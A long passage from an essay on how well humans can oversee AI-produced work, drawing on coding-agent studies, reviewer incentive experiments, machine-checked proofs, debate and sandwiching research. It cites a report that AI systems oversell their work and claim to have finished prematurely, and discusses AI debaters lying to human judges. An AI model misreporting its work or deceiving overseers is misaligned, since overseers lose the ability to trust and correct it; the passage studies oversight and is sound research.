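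Pearl and Bareinboim record such judgments in a "selection diagram", which shows the causes of an outcome and marks each one that might work differently in the target. Leaving a cause unmarked means assuming that it works the same way in the study and the target. If every cause is marked, the study contributes nothing. Anyone who holds the middle view must therefore say which causes they leave unmarked, and why. Pearl and Bareinboim write that researchers rarely do this and instead "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private."

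*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure for determining from the diagram whether the transfer is possible. The procedure also identifies which quantities can come from the original experiment and which we must measure in the target. It can't verify that the diagram is right.

### A transfer with numbers

The coding-agent experiment suits this approach because the researchers followed each silent defect through several steps. In most repairs, the participant ran a task-specific check, got evidence that exposed the defect, recognized the defect and repaired it. Multiplying the shares that passed each step (40/71 × 35/40 × 30/35 × 26/30) gives 37%, slightly below the overall repair rate of 39% because two repairs happened another way.

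We can now change the steps we expect to differ. Suppose the work is harder to check, so a relevant check is only half as likely to produce revealing evidence. Suppose also that trained reviewers run a relevant check 90% of the time. No study has measured either change.

| Scenario | Ran a relevant check | Check gave revealing evidence | Recognized the defect | Repaired it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
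| As measured | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 37% |
| Less checkable work | 0.56 | 0.44 (assumed) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 18% |
| Trained reviewers | 0.90 (assumed) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 59% |
| Both changes | 0.90 (assumed) | 0.44 (assumed) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 29% |

The calculation shows what the answer depends on, but the last three results are not forecasts. If relevant checks become half as informative, even reviewers who always run one would repair only about 33% of defects, a smaller share than the participants repaired. Training people to check more would then not be enough, and the company would need better checks. The next thing to measure is therefore how often a sensible check of the real work would expose a flaw.

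### Experiments built to resemble future oversight

Researchers can also design an experiment around the kind of oversight they want to study. Irving and Askell proposed this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which was more truthful and useful. AI systems could not yet debate well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters. The experiments would test whether human judges are good enough.

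They list conditions that would make such an experiment informative. The researchers must know the true answer, the false answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge must have some facts to check, and anything that would expose a human liar should also expose a lying AI. In one game, the debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog. A judge could catch a human liar by demanding many details within 15 seconds, but an AI might invent them easily.

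The coding-agent experiment meets the first two conditions. It meets the third less well, because many participants could probably have written the short programs themselves. Irving and Askell also want debaters who have practiced until they find the winning strategy, since an honest debater might beat a clumsy liar but lose to a skilled one. The coding agent's planted defects had not been refined through any such practice.

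One of their informal trials shows how an experiment can reveal a cause without establishing a rate. Two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science, and the non-expert judge chose the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realized it. A single debate gives almost no evidence of how often judges go wrong, but this one suggested a fix, and in the next trial they let a judge ask questions during the debate.

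Irving and Askell also give a reason why rates might matter. They suspect that debate may work with judges above some level of ability and fail with judges below it, because debate would amplify both good and bad judgment. If so, a developer who knows every cause of poor judgment still has to find out whether its judges are above that level. They present this as an intuition, and the level needed might vary by question.

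### Objections to the middle view

The calculation changed one step and held the others fixed, but the steps may not be independent. Dissanayake and colleagues report results separately for the two rounds, and every step improved after participants saw how their first solutions had performed.

| Step | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a relevant check | 18 of 36 (50%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |
| Check gave revealing evidence | 15 of 18 (83%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
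| Recognized the defect | 11 of 15 (73%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Repaired it | 9 of 11 (82%) | 17 of 19 (89%) |

If we had taken the first-round figures and raised only the share of relevant checks to 63%, we would have predicted that participants would repair 31% of the defects by this route in the second round. They repaired 49%, so training might help more than the calculation suggests. It might also help less, because the people who ran relevant checks without training may have been the best at interpreting them. In that case, the later shares would fall once everyone ran such checks. Harder work could also lower several shares at once, since evidence about a complicated system is harder to produce and to understand.

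The target may also contain causes of failure that were absent from the study. Steel discusses policies that change the system they act on, and Trott retells one of the examples. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first most people were better off. Then landowners found that renting harvesting machines suited the faster schedule better than hiring workers. Poorer villagers lost wages, and the customs through which landowners had supported them broke down. Even someone who understood the village perfectly before the project might not have predicted this.

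AI could change oversight in a similar way. Reviewers who are given an AI helper may stop looking for problems it doesn't mention. Reviewers might also recognize a flaw but fail to persuade managers to delay a release, a step that has no counterpart in the experiment. Training that favors convincing errors could change several steps at once. The causes found in the coding studies are therefore at best a starting point for investigation.

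Critics can also object that a view that predicts no rate is hard to refute. If overseers catch 20% of flaws, its supporters can say the same causes were at work, and if they catch 80%, that the causes were present but weaker. The objection is fair if supporters say only that the causes "may" recur. They can avoid it by predicting at what point in a review most failures will occur. In the coding-agent experiment, most misses happened because the participant never checked anything specific to the task. If a company planted flaws in the work its reviewers check and found that most misses came after the reviewers had seen revealing evidence, the main cause of failure there would be different from the one in the experiment.

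People who hold the middle view can also predict what will help. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that coding tools could list the requirements that the passing tests did not check, though they did not test this. If vague checking is the cause in both settings, the list should help both students and professional reviewers. If it helped only the students, the middle view would be wrong about that cause.

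## How far the work can be checked

How often a sensible check exposes a flaw depends largely on how easy the work is to verify, so oversight of advanced AI could be worse or better than the coding studies suggest. Nobody can test a safety assessment by running it, as a participant could with the gym's billing program. But a computer can now check some mathematical proofs far more reliably than the participants checked that program.

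### What makes work easy to check

The gym program was easy to check for four reasons. There was an agreed standard of correctness, because the instructions specified how refunds affect the total. Testing took little effort, since one example with a refund would expose the error. The program returned its answer at once, so feedback was quick. And participants could fix the mistake before it could cost anyone money.

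Other work has only some of these advantages. In Perry and colleagues' signing task, security specialists would agree that predictable random numbers are a flaw, but running the code doesn't reveal them. A broken backup is easy to repair, but only before somebody needs it. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing work into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter wanted to separate out work that is merely expensive to check, because AI will probably take it over much sooner. Overseers need the same distinction, because a bigger budget helps with expensive checks but doesn't resolve disagreements among experts about what counts as right.

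Quick feedback also helps people improve. Participants in the coding-agent experiment fixed far more defects after learning how well their first solutions did. Overseers who never find out whether their approvals were right can't improve this way.

The chance to repair a mistake depends on how dangerous it is to get feedback. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect in the body. Someone training an AI to make money can start with a pretend trading account and move on to a real one, accepting more risk at each step. For alignment research, the most direct test would be to release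 a very powerful system and see whether it causes a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues add that scientists correct mistakes well in fields like physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify.

The studies probably overrepresent work that is easy to check, because researchers who study programmers need tasks they can grade. *Benchmarking Real Work* makes the same complaint about tests of AI ability. People who build those tests also need gradeable tasks, so they leave out tasks whose goal is unclear or whose success is hard to establish, although such tasks are common in long software projects.

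### Crisp and fuzzy tasks, and where code belongs

In 2024, Jan Leike drew a related distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Bowkis and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum, with proving a theorem near the crisp end and deciding what a research paper implies near the fuzzy end.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to oversee. It's hard to define exactly what makes something look like a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that people also systematically misjudge. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though his team's research on scalable oversight focused on them for much of 2025. He hopes researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing work with a measurable result, such as how much of a strong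 model's ability a weaker supervisor can bring out. One commenter objected that this score doesn't capture the hard part of the problem.

Bowkis and colleagues class experiment code as crisp, but Leike's own example of a crisp task was a coding competition, in which an automatic checker marks each entry. Experiment code usually has no such checker. Somebody has to decide whether the code measures what the researcher intended, and critics of the classification argue that this is a fuzzy task.

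Suppose an agent writes code to compare ten ways of training a model to be honest, and the code counts refusals as honest answers. The program runs, its tests pass because the data reaches the right places, and the method that produces the most refusals scores highest. Whether the scoring is wrong depends on what the researcher meant by honesty, which they may never have specified in the instructions.

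The critics also doubt that later experiments will reveal such mistakes. Researchers look harder for a bug when a result disappoints them than when it is the one they hoped for. Repeated experiments may therefore remove the errors that make a method look bad but leave those that make it look good.

Bowkis and colleagues concede that tasks which appear crisp "contain many judgement calls about details". For instance, an agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what it finds. Most of these choices may barely affect the conclusion, but a reviewer still has to work out which ones do. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems oversell their work and prematurely claim to have finished mostly on larger or harder tasks, and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

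I expect both sides would agree on the two simplest cases. Whether code passes its tests is clear-cut, but whether it does what someone wanted is clear-cut only if that person has said precisely what they wanted, and researchers rarely do.

If the critics are right, the coding studies become a better guide to one part of advanced oversight, the review of research code. A reviewer of research code has much the same job as a participant in the coding-agent experiment, who had to work out what the request implied and whether the program did it. Reviewers could easily make the participants' usual mistake of never checking anything specific to the task. They may also fail more often, because the participants at least had the requirements in writing. But the argument that code is a best case becomes weaker, because if code was never especially easy to check, poor results on it give less reason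 to expect much worse results elsewhere.

### Checking code without knowing what it should do

To check a program, a reviewer has to know what somebody wanted it to do. If a country taxes the first $10,000 of income at 10% and anything above that at 20%, someone who earns $15,000 owes $2,000. A program that applies the 20% rate to the whole income returns $3,000. Its arithmetic is correct, and the program would be right in a country whose law worked that way, so a reviewer needs to know the law to call it a bug.

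Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested how well AI reviewers find bugs of this kind. Each experiment used five short Python functions, each with one planted bug, and the model reviewed each function five times without a specification. The first set contained textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Anthropic's Claude found all five in every run.

The bugs in the second set were errors only by the conventions of a particular field. In all five runs, Claude caught the tax error and an insurance program that always divided the annual premium by 365 instead of the actual number of days in the year. Both contained clues, since programmers often treat a fixed 365 as suspicious and the flat tax rate was visible in the arithmetic. Claude caught an error about company shares in four of five runs. Another program estimated interest rates between two known dates by a method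 that bond traders don't use. In all five runs, Claude declared that method correct and complained about something else.

Zietsman had to run this experiment twice. In the first version, the comments describing each function stated the convention, so they were in effect a specification, and Claude could simply compare the code with them.

A third experiment tested four AI reviewers from different products on five new bugs. One program swapped the fuel reserves that jet and piston aircraft must carry. Google's Gemini caught this every time, but Claude described the swapped figures as the official rule in all five runs. None of the four ever caught a violation of a medical coding rule about which codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Using several models therefore helped only when at least one of them had learned the rule.

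Tests written from the conventions caught every bug, but Zietsman knew where the bugs were when writing them, so ordinary tests would do worse. The experiments were also tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis. The range of 0% to 100% shows how much detection can depend on background knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how often AI reviewers miss real bugs. Newer models will have learned more published conventions, but they still won't have a company's unpublished policy or a researcher's intentions unless someone provides them.

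An overseer who can't follow every line may still be the only one who knows what the work was for. This limits how far AI reviewers can replace people, and it suggests that people are most useful for judging whether the work serves its purpose. Participants in the coding studies rarely had this kind of knowledge, because the researchers had invented the tasks.

### Proofs that a computer can check

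Mathematics now has a clear case of people accepting work they could not have produced and can barely read. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, about the equations of fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine, a group of 10,000 AI agents found the solution. The written proof is 166 pages long. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Mathematicians nevertheless believe it is correct.

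OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small core program in Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone can run the check, so nobody has to trust OpenAI or the agents. This matters in a dispute like the one over Navier–Stokes, which Maynard called a "scrappy, messy battle". *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Lean also played a major role in a separate project by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge.

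Such checks have only recently become practical. Cook (2026) recalls in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing proofs a machine could verify used to be extremely tedious. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate that proof into Lean and verify it.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, because Lean can't. If somebody defined "smooth flow" so strictly that no flow qualified, Lean would accept any claim about all smooth flows, because there would be no exceptions. Even a faithful statement may differ from the one a reader has in mind. The official Navier–Stokes problem can be settled by proving any one of four statements. OpenAI proved the two known as C and D, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. A reader who wanted to know whether a fluid can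 break down without such a force would have to notice that C and D don't answer that question.

Reading a statement is much less work than reading 166 pages, and de Moura, who created Lean, argues that formal mathematics is easier to read than to write. Even so, the programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues were poor at judging assertions, which are also short formal statements. The Navier–Stokes statements are much less likely to be misjudged, because mathematicians have had an official version to compare them with since 2000 and many experts can read the same few definitions. A specification for a company's billing software might have only one reader, with little time to check it.

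Machine-checked proof therefore shows that oversight can work despite a large capability gap. It also removes the mistake behind many misses in the coding studies, since a proof that passes Lean's check establishes the formal statement. The detection rates from those studies have almost no bearing on errors inside such a proof, but they are more relevant to errors in the statement. The method works only where people can state precisely what they want, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a claim such as "this model will remain honest after release".

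### When experts disagree

Research proposals are much harder to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Its labels came from ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, who scored 135 AI-written proposals. Other researchers agreed with the final labels an estimated 77% of the time and the best model did so 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

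The 77% was measured on the clearest cases. At first, researchers who judged the same pair of proposals agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their scores with a partner and revise them. The test included only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researcher who supplied the label felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

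Agreement across all the judgments was 49% after researchers talked to a colleague, slightly lower than before, but it was 68% among the judgments they then made with strong confidence. This is more encouraging than the coding studies, in which confidence was only weakly related to whether people were right. However, the 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons, and two researchers can agree confidently and both be wrong.

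The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In about a third of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know about earlier work. Better writing and more careful reading could prevent many of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about questions such as whether a technique would work on other models, which an experiment might eventually settle. The researchers also gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, which accounted for 21% of disagreements and which no experiment would settle.

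Ten researchers took part in TASTE, and some judged work outside their specialty, so the exact figures may not hold for the whole field. TASTE also covered only proposals, and finished research might be easier to judge because it has results. But the detection rates from the coding studies have no clear equivalent for research proposals, because there is no agreed list of which proposals are flawed.

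### Which research people can evaluate

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they ask whether a precise measure improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they can only evaluate the work by thinking and arguing about it.

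Carlsmith attributes the success of normal science to experiments that test ideas and to formal methods such as mathematics. Research counts as conceptual in the sense used here only if those checks are unavailable when someone has to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't qualify, because people could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

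Carlsmith thinks much alignment research looks like normal science. For example, researchers can train a model on insecure code, see whether it misbehaves in other ways, and repeat the experiment quickly. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating this work and more worried about evaluating conceptual work, such as identifying new dangers or constructing a safety case. A safety case can draw on hundreds of good experiments, but somebody still has to judge whether together they show that the system is safe.

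Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic about the experiments too, because of the gap between the systems researchers can test and future ones. The disagreement is partly about how wide that gap is. A biologist who tests a drug on mice faces a similar gap, but can then run a careful trial on people. Carlsmith accepts that alignment researchers may not get a second try if a flawed safety case leads to a catastrophe.

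Carlsmith proposes using AI to do large amounts of experimental research on evaluation itself. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people catch them with AI help. This would extend something like the coding-agent experiment to conceptual work.

### Which target tasks resemble the studied ones

The work that people must oversee at an AI company varies widely in the four respects that made the gym program easy to check.

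| Work to check | Agreed standard | Cheap test | Quick feedback | Chance to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short program in a study | Yes, in writing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary company software | Mostly | Often | Usually | Usually |
| Code for a safety experiment | Partly, and often unwritten | For crashes, less for wrong measurements | Only if the result looks odd | Until someone relies on the result |
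| Machine-checked proof | Yes, if the statement is right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Choice between research proposals | Weak | No | After months | Yes, at the cost of time |
| Overall safety assessment | Weak | No | Perhaps only after release | Perhaps not |

These ratings are rough judgments, and individual projects will differ. Ordinary software is closest to what the researchers studied. It is also a large part of the work that needs overseeing, since AI now writes most of the leading companies' code. Code for safety experiments is the next closest. People checking either kind of code will probably fail in the same ways the participants did, though flaws in research code are likely to be harder to spot.

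The studies are a poor guide to the other tasks. For proofs, a proof checker does most of the checking that participants did badly. Reviewers of proposals and safety assessments lack the clear standard that participants had and often failed to use. It would be reasonable to expect more undetected mistakes in these reviews, given the nature of the work and disagreements like those in TASTE, but the coding results add little support for that expectation.

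The tasks also depend on one another. A safety assessment may rest on an honesty experiment whose code counts refusals as honest answers. People writing the assessment could reason carefully about the published result and still reach the wrong conclusion because a reviewer missed an ordinary bug several steps earlier. The coding studies are directly relevant to that kind of code review.

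## The overseer's incentives and expertise

A company can choose who checks a safety assessment and what they gain by checking it well, even though it can't make the assessment as easy to check as the gym program. Study participants usually gain little. *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies* (Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina, 2024) reviewed 163 papers, published from 2017 to 2022, on studies of people with programming skills. In the papers that reported task length, practical tasks took a median of one hour. Only 48 papers mentioned paying participants money, and the median payment was about $26.

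People who dismiss the coding studies often assume that stronger incentives and better reviewers would prevent most of the misses. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, mostly in experiments without AI-written code. "Incentives" covers several things that may have different effects: the harm a missed flaw would do, the reviewer's pay, the time available, whether the reviewer has to answer for the result, and whether anybody asked the reviewer to look for that kind of flaw.

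### Telling reviewers what to look for

The largest effects came from a simple instruction. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people, most with at least three years of professional experience, review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a website. The code had two planted flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a certain database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

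In one group of 33, who received no special instructions, only 1 found the leaked password and 7 found the weak method. The researchers told another group of 41 that they were interested in security issues and explained what a vulnerability is. In that group, 19 found the password and 25 found the weak method.

Braz and colleagues report that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure compares odds (the number who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't), not probabilities. The share who found the weak method roughly tripled, and the share who found the leak rose from 3% to 46%. Everyone reviewed the same flawed code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction also makes reviewers reject sound code.

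Two other groups received the instruction and a security checklist. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had only the seven relevant to this code. Both covered the two flaws, but neither produced a significant improvement over the instruction alone. More than half of the people with a checklist still missed the leaked password.

Reviewers without the instruction most often explained that they had been looking at other things, had overlooked the relevant lines or didn't know enough. The one person who noticed the leak worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs.

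Instructions also matter when people write code. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues had 40 computer science students build the registration page for a social network. A secure site stores each password only in a scrambled form that is very hard to reverse. The researchers told half of the students to store passwords securely, and 12 of those 20 made a real attempt. None of the other 20 handed in a secure solution.

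Prompting developers less directly seems to help less. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked half of 138 developers to write down how their password code should behave before they started coding. This improved security only slightly.

An instruction helps only with flaws that somebody has thought of. For example, a company can tell its reviewers to check whether an honesty test counts refusals as honest answers, but only if it knows that this might happen. Telling people about security isn't always enough either. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment by Mousavi and colleagues knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but they still rarely mentioned it in their prompts.

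### Higher stakes and higher pay

Fifteen of the 28 students who had not stored passwords securely said they would have done so for a real employer. In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested that claim by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos, and revealed the study only after the work was done. They left one freelancer, who had suspected a study, out of the statistics.

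Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, then gave freelancers a similar task but told them it was research.

| Participants | Secure when not told to be | Secure when told to be |
|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real (first submission) | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

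Freelancers who thought that real people's passwords were at risk did no better at storing them securely than those in a second study who knew they were being studied. Danilova and colleagues conclude that the deception had no large effect. However, some participants in the second study used a programming framework with built-in support for secure storage, which may have raised their scores and hidden a benefit of believing the job was real. The stakes were also modest, and someone deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system might take far more care.

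The instruction made people try, but some didn't know enough to do it well. Of the 13 freelancers who followed it successfully, 5 used MD5, which earned them one point out of seven for security. Four others who had received the instruction used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse.

The same study varied pay. At first, 6 of the 20 freelancers who had accepted €100 stored passwords securely, compared with 11 of the 22 who had accepted €200. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the groups were so small that only a large effect would have been significant, and Naiakshina and colleagues advise against dismissing pay on this evidence. Higher pay did make freelancers more likely to take the job. When the description asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 accepted the lower offer and 14 of 20 accepted the higher one. Higher pay may therefore help a company more by attracting people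 than by making each of them more careful.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, reports a larger experiment at Google DeepMind that tested a bonus for accuracy. The researchers paid people by the hour to judge whether AI-written sentences were factually correct, and some could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The researchers looked at sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. People without AI help were right 67.3% of the time with no bonus and 68.9% with one, which is not a significant difference. The bonus didn't significantly improve accuracy for people with AI help either, and those who saw the AI's verdicts still followed them too often.

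The most hopeful result was for people without AI help, whose accuracy on sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus. A careful person is most useful where the AI is wrong, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons. People also seemed to work more slowly when a bonus was available, so they may have tried harder without becoming much more accurate overall.

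The evidence on time and accountability is weaker, because none of these experiments assigned people to different deadlines or made some of them answer for their decisions. In the Java experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the leaked password, and those who were interrupted for longer were less likely to. Neither pattern was significant for the weak method. Three of the uninstructed reviewers who missed the weak method said finding it wasn't their responsibility. But people whose jobs included looking for vulnerabilities were not significantly better at finding either flaw once the analysis accounted for other differences between reviewers.

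### When accepting the AI's answer is rational

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that even a perfectly rational person may accept an AI's answer when their own would be better. Suppose someone can either accept the answer or do the task alone. They receive a reward γ if the final answer is right and a penalty β if it is wrong, and working alone costs them effort λ. Let P_AI be the AI's chance of being right and P_H the person's chance when working alone. Accepting is the better choice for them when

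P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

In an invented example, the AI is right 90% of the time and a careful reviewer 95% of the time. If the burden of careful review is 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 10, the reviewer should accept the AI's answer, because the AI's accuracy of 0.90 is above 0.95 − 1/10 = 0.85. If the reward and penalty add up to 100, the threshold rises to 0.94 and the reviewer should do the work. But if a deadline or a long queue then raises the burden to 10, the threshold falls back to 0.85 and the reviewer should accept the AI's answer again.

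The stakes in this formula are the reviewer's own. A mistake that could cost a company billions affects the reviewer's choice only if the reviewer cares about the loss or has to answer for it. A reward for shipping on time makes the problem worse. If approving immediately earns the reviewer an extra 5, with stakes again at 100 and an effort cost of 1, the right-hand side becomes 0.95 − 6/100, or 0.89. The reviewer should now accept, even though the work is the same.

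Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses for independent work in a study of 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw an AI's answer and chose whether to accept it or answer alone. One group earned money for correct answers. In a second group, half of that money depended on choosing to answer alone. A third group could earn a larger bonus for answering alone, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

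| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| For any correct answer | 51% | 64.3% |
| Bonus for answering alone | 13% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly changed people's behavior but barely changed their accuracy. Some people in the second group chose to answer alone and then entered the AI's answer anyway, and several said they did this for the money. The targeted bonus worked best on photographs where people tend to outperform the AI, raising accuracy from 50% to 57%. It also increased mental effort, and people completed fewer photographs.

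A software company that paid reviewers for every objection might get many trivial ones. Paying only for real flaws would be better, but the company would need a way to recognize them, such as planting flaws or waiting for failures. Holstein and colleagues note that such bonuses are harder to use where quality is subjective or results take a long time to appear. Much of the work of judging whether an AI system is safe has at least one of these problems.

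They also name medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as fields where large caseloads and time pressure make independent judgment difficult. Reviewers of AI-written code are in a similar position, since most of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues thought line-by-line review couldn't keep up. Laboratory studies can put participants under less pressure. Jain and colleagues encouraged theirs to judge fewer sentences and spend more time on each, and nobody was waiting to release a product. But even the freelancers, who had no strict deadline, concentrated on making the code work, and one asked for another €20 to add secure storage.

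The formula also shows a limit to what incentives can do. If the AI is more likely than the reviewer to be right, accepting its answer is the better choice however high the stakes are. Real reviewers have options the formula leaves out, such as running a test or asking a colleague, that don't require redoing the work. But their incentive to do so still depends on how likely they are to find something the AI missed.

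### Students, professionals and specialists

Professionals did better than students at storing passwords. *On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020) repeated the experiment with developers employed by companies in Germany. Naiakshina (2020) compares all the groups in the thesis *Don't Blame Developers!* and reports that the 36 company developers produced significantly more secure solutions than students. They also chose significantly better technical settings than students or freelancers. The instruction to store passwords securely still had a significant effect on them, as it did on the other groups.

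Drawing on this and related work, *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) concludes that students can stand in for professionals in studies of whether a change helps, but are a poor guide to how well professionals will perform. This fits the view that causes carry over but rates do not, at least for one task and one cause.

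Employment at a company is only a rough measure of expertise, and years of experience may be a worse one. In the Java experiment, years of professional development and years of Java made no significant difference to finding either flaw. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions in which a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a serious access-control flaw that more senior participants missed. This is a single case, but Kaufman and colleagues also found no link between experience and the ability to judge assertions. Self-rated skill did seem to matter in the experiment with planted coding-agent defects.

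These results make more sense if finding a flaw depends on knowing about that particular flaw. Reviewers who found the weak password method often said they already knew that MD5 was broken, and the reviewer who found the leaked password had seen warnings about similar leaks. General expertise may leave gaps. Many of the security specialists in the experiment by Oh and colleagues didn't know the details of safe encryption. A company would probably gain more by choosing reviewers who know the likely flaws than by choosing the most senior people.

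Some studies suggest that skill with AI tools also helps. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, one developer systematically questioned the AI after finishing the code and found additional vulnerabilities. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people who gave the assistant more structure tended to write safer code. Neither study assigned people to work in these ways, so those who did may simply have known more.

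Practice in judging AI output may have a larger effect. During the DeepMind experiments, average accuracy among people working without AI help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The later group included people who had done the task before, and Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice, although they didn't follow one fixed group. Practice also changed how useful the AI's help was. Earlier in the project, search results and quoted evidence had improved people's judgments of difficult sentences, but they no longer helped the more practiced group. Help that pushed people toward a verdict now made them less accurate. A company that trains its reviewers and gives them an AI helper can't assume it will get the full benefit of both.

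### Expertise compared with the system

An expert's absolute skill is how well they can do or judge the work, and their relative skill is how that compares with the AI system's skill. A security engineer who recognizes 80% of a certain kind of flaw may be far better than today's assistant but far worse than its successor, even though the engineer's ability hasn't declined. The company developers' advantage over students was in absolute skill, so we can't tell from it how useful they would be alongside a system that outperformed both groups.

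The DeepMind experiments show why comparing average accuracy can mislead. The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, which made it much more accurate than people working without help. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human judges was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human judgments for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the human judges could see the AI's search results and evidence.

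An overseer who is weaker than a system overall can therefore still correct some of its mistakes, but only if they know where the system is weak. The fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to this, but people would not have seen the cases in which it was confidently wrong. As a system improves, people may also outperform it in fewer cases, so the same method could become less useful.

### Sandwiching experiments

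Researchers can study a capability gap before AI outperforms experts by using overseers who are less skilled than the model. Cotra proposed this technique, called sandwiching, in 2021. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) was an early test of it.

Anthropic chose tasks that specialists can do but that neither the model nor an unaided participant could do reliably. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The other asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to read. Participants who chatted with an AI assistant that was often wrong did substantially better than they had alone, and better than the assistant did alone. Anthropic called this simple chat a trivial baseline for scalable oversight and found the result encouraging.

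The gain doesn't necessarily show that people could tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose a person knows 40 of 100 answers and the model gets 60 right, including 25 of those 40. The person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the rest, where it gets 35 right. Together they score 75 without the person evaluating any of the model's arguments. If a later model gets 90 right, including everything the person knows, the same strategy scores 90, no better than the model alone.

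Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this strategy when they reanalyzed Anthropic's data. Participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. We would expect this if people quickly answered the questions they knew and had longer conversations about the ones they didn't. Those questions are also harder, so the result doesn't show that talking to the assistant made people less accurate.

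### When checking did worse than copying

Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. Their 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that a GPT-3.5 model, asked directly, would be right about exactly three of the four. Participants knew the model was right most of the time. They answered alone, then questioned the model, and then could change their answer.

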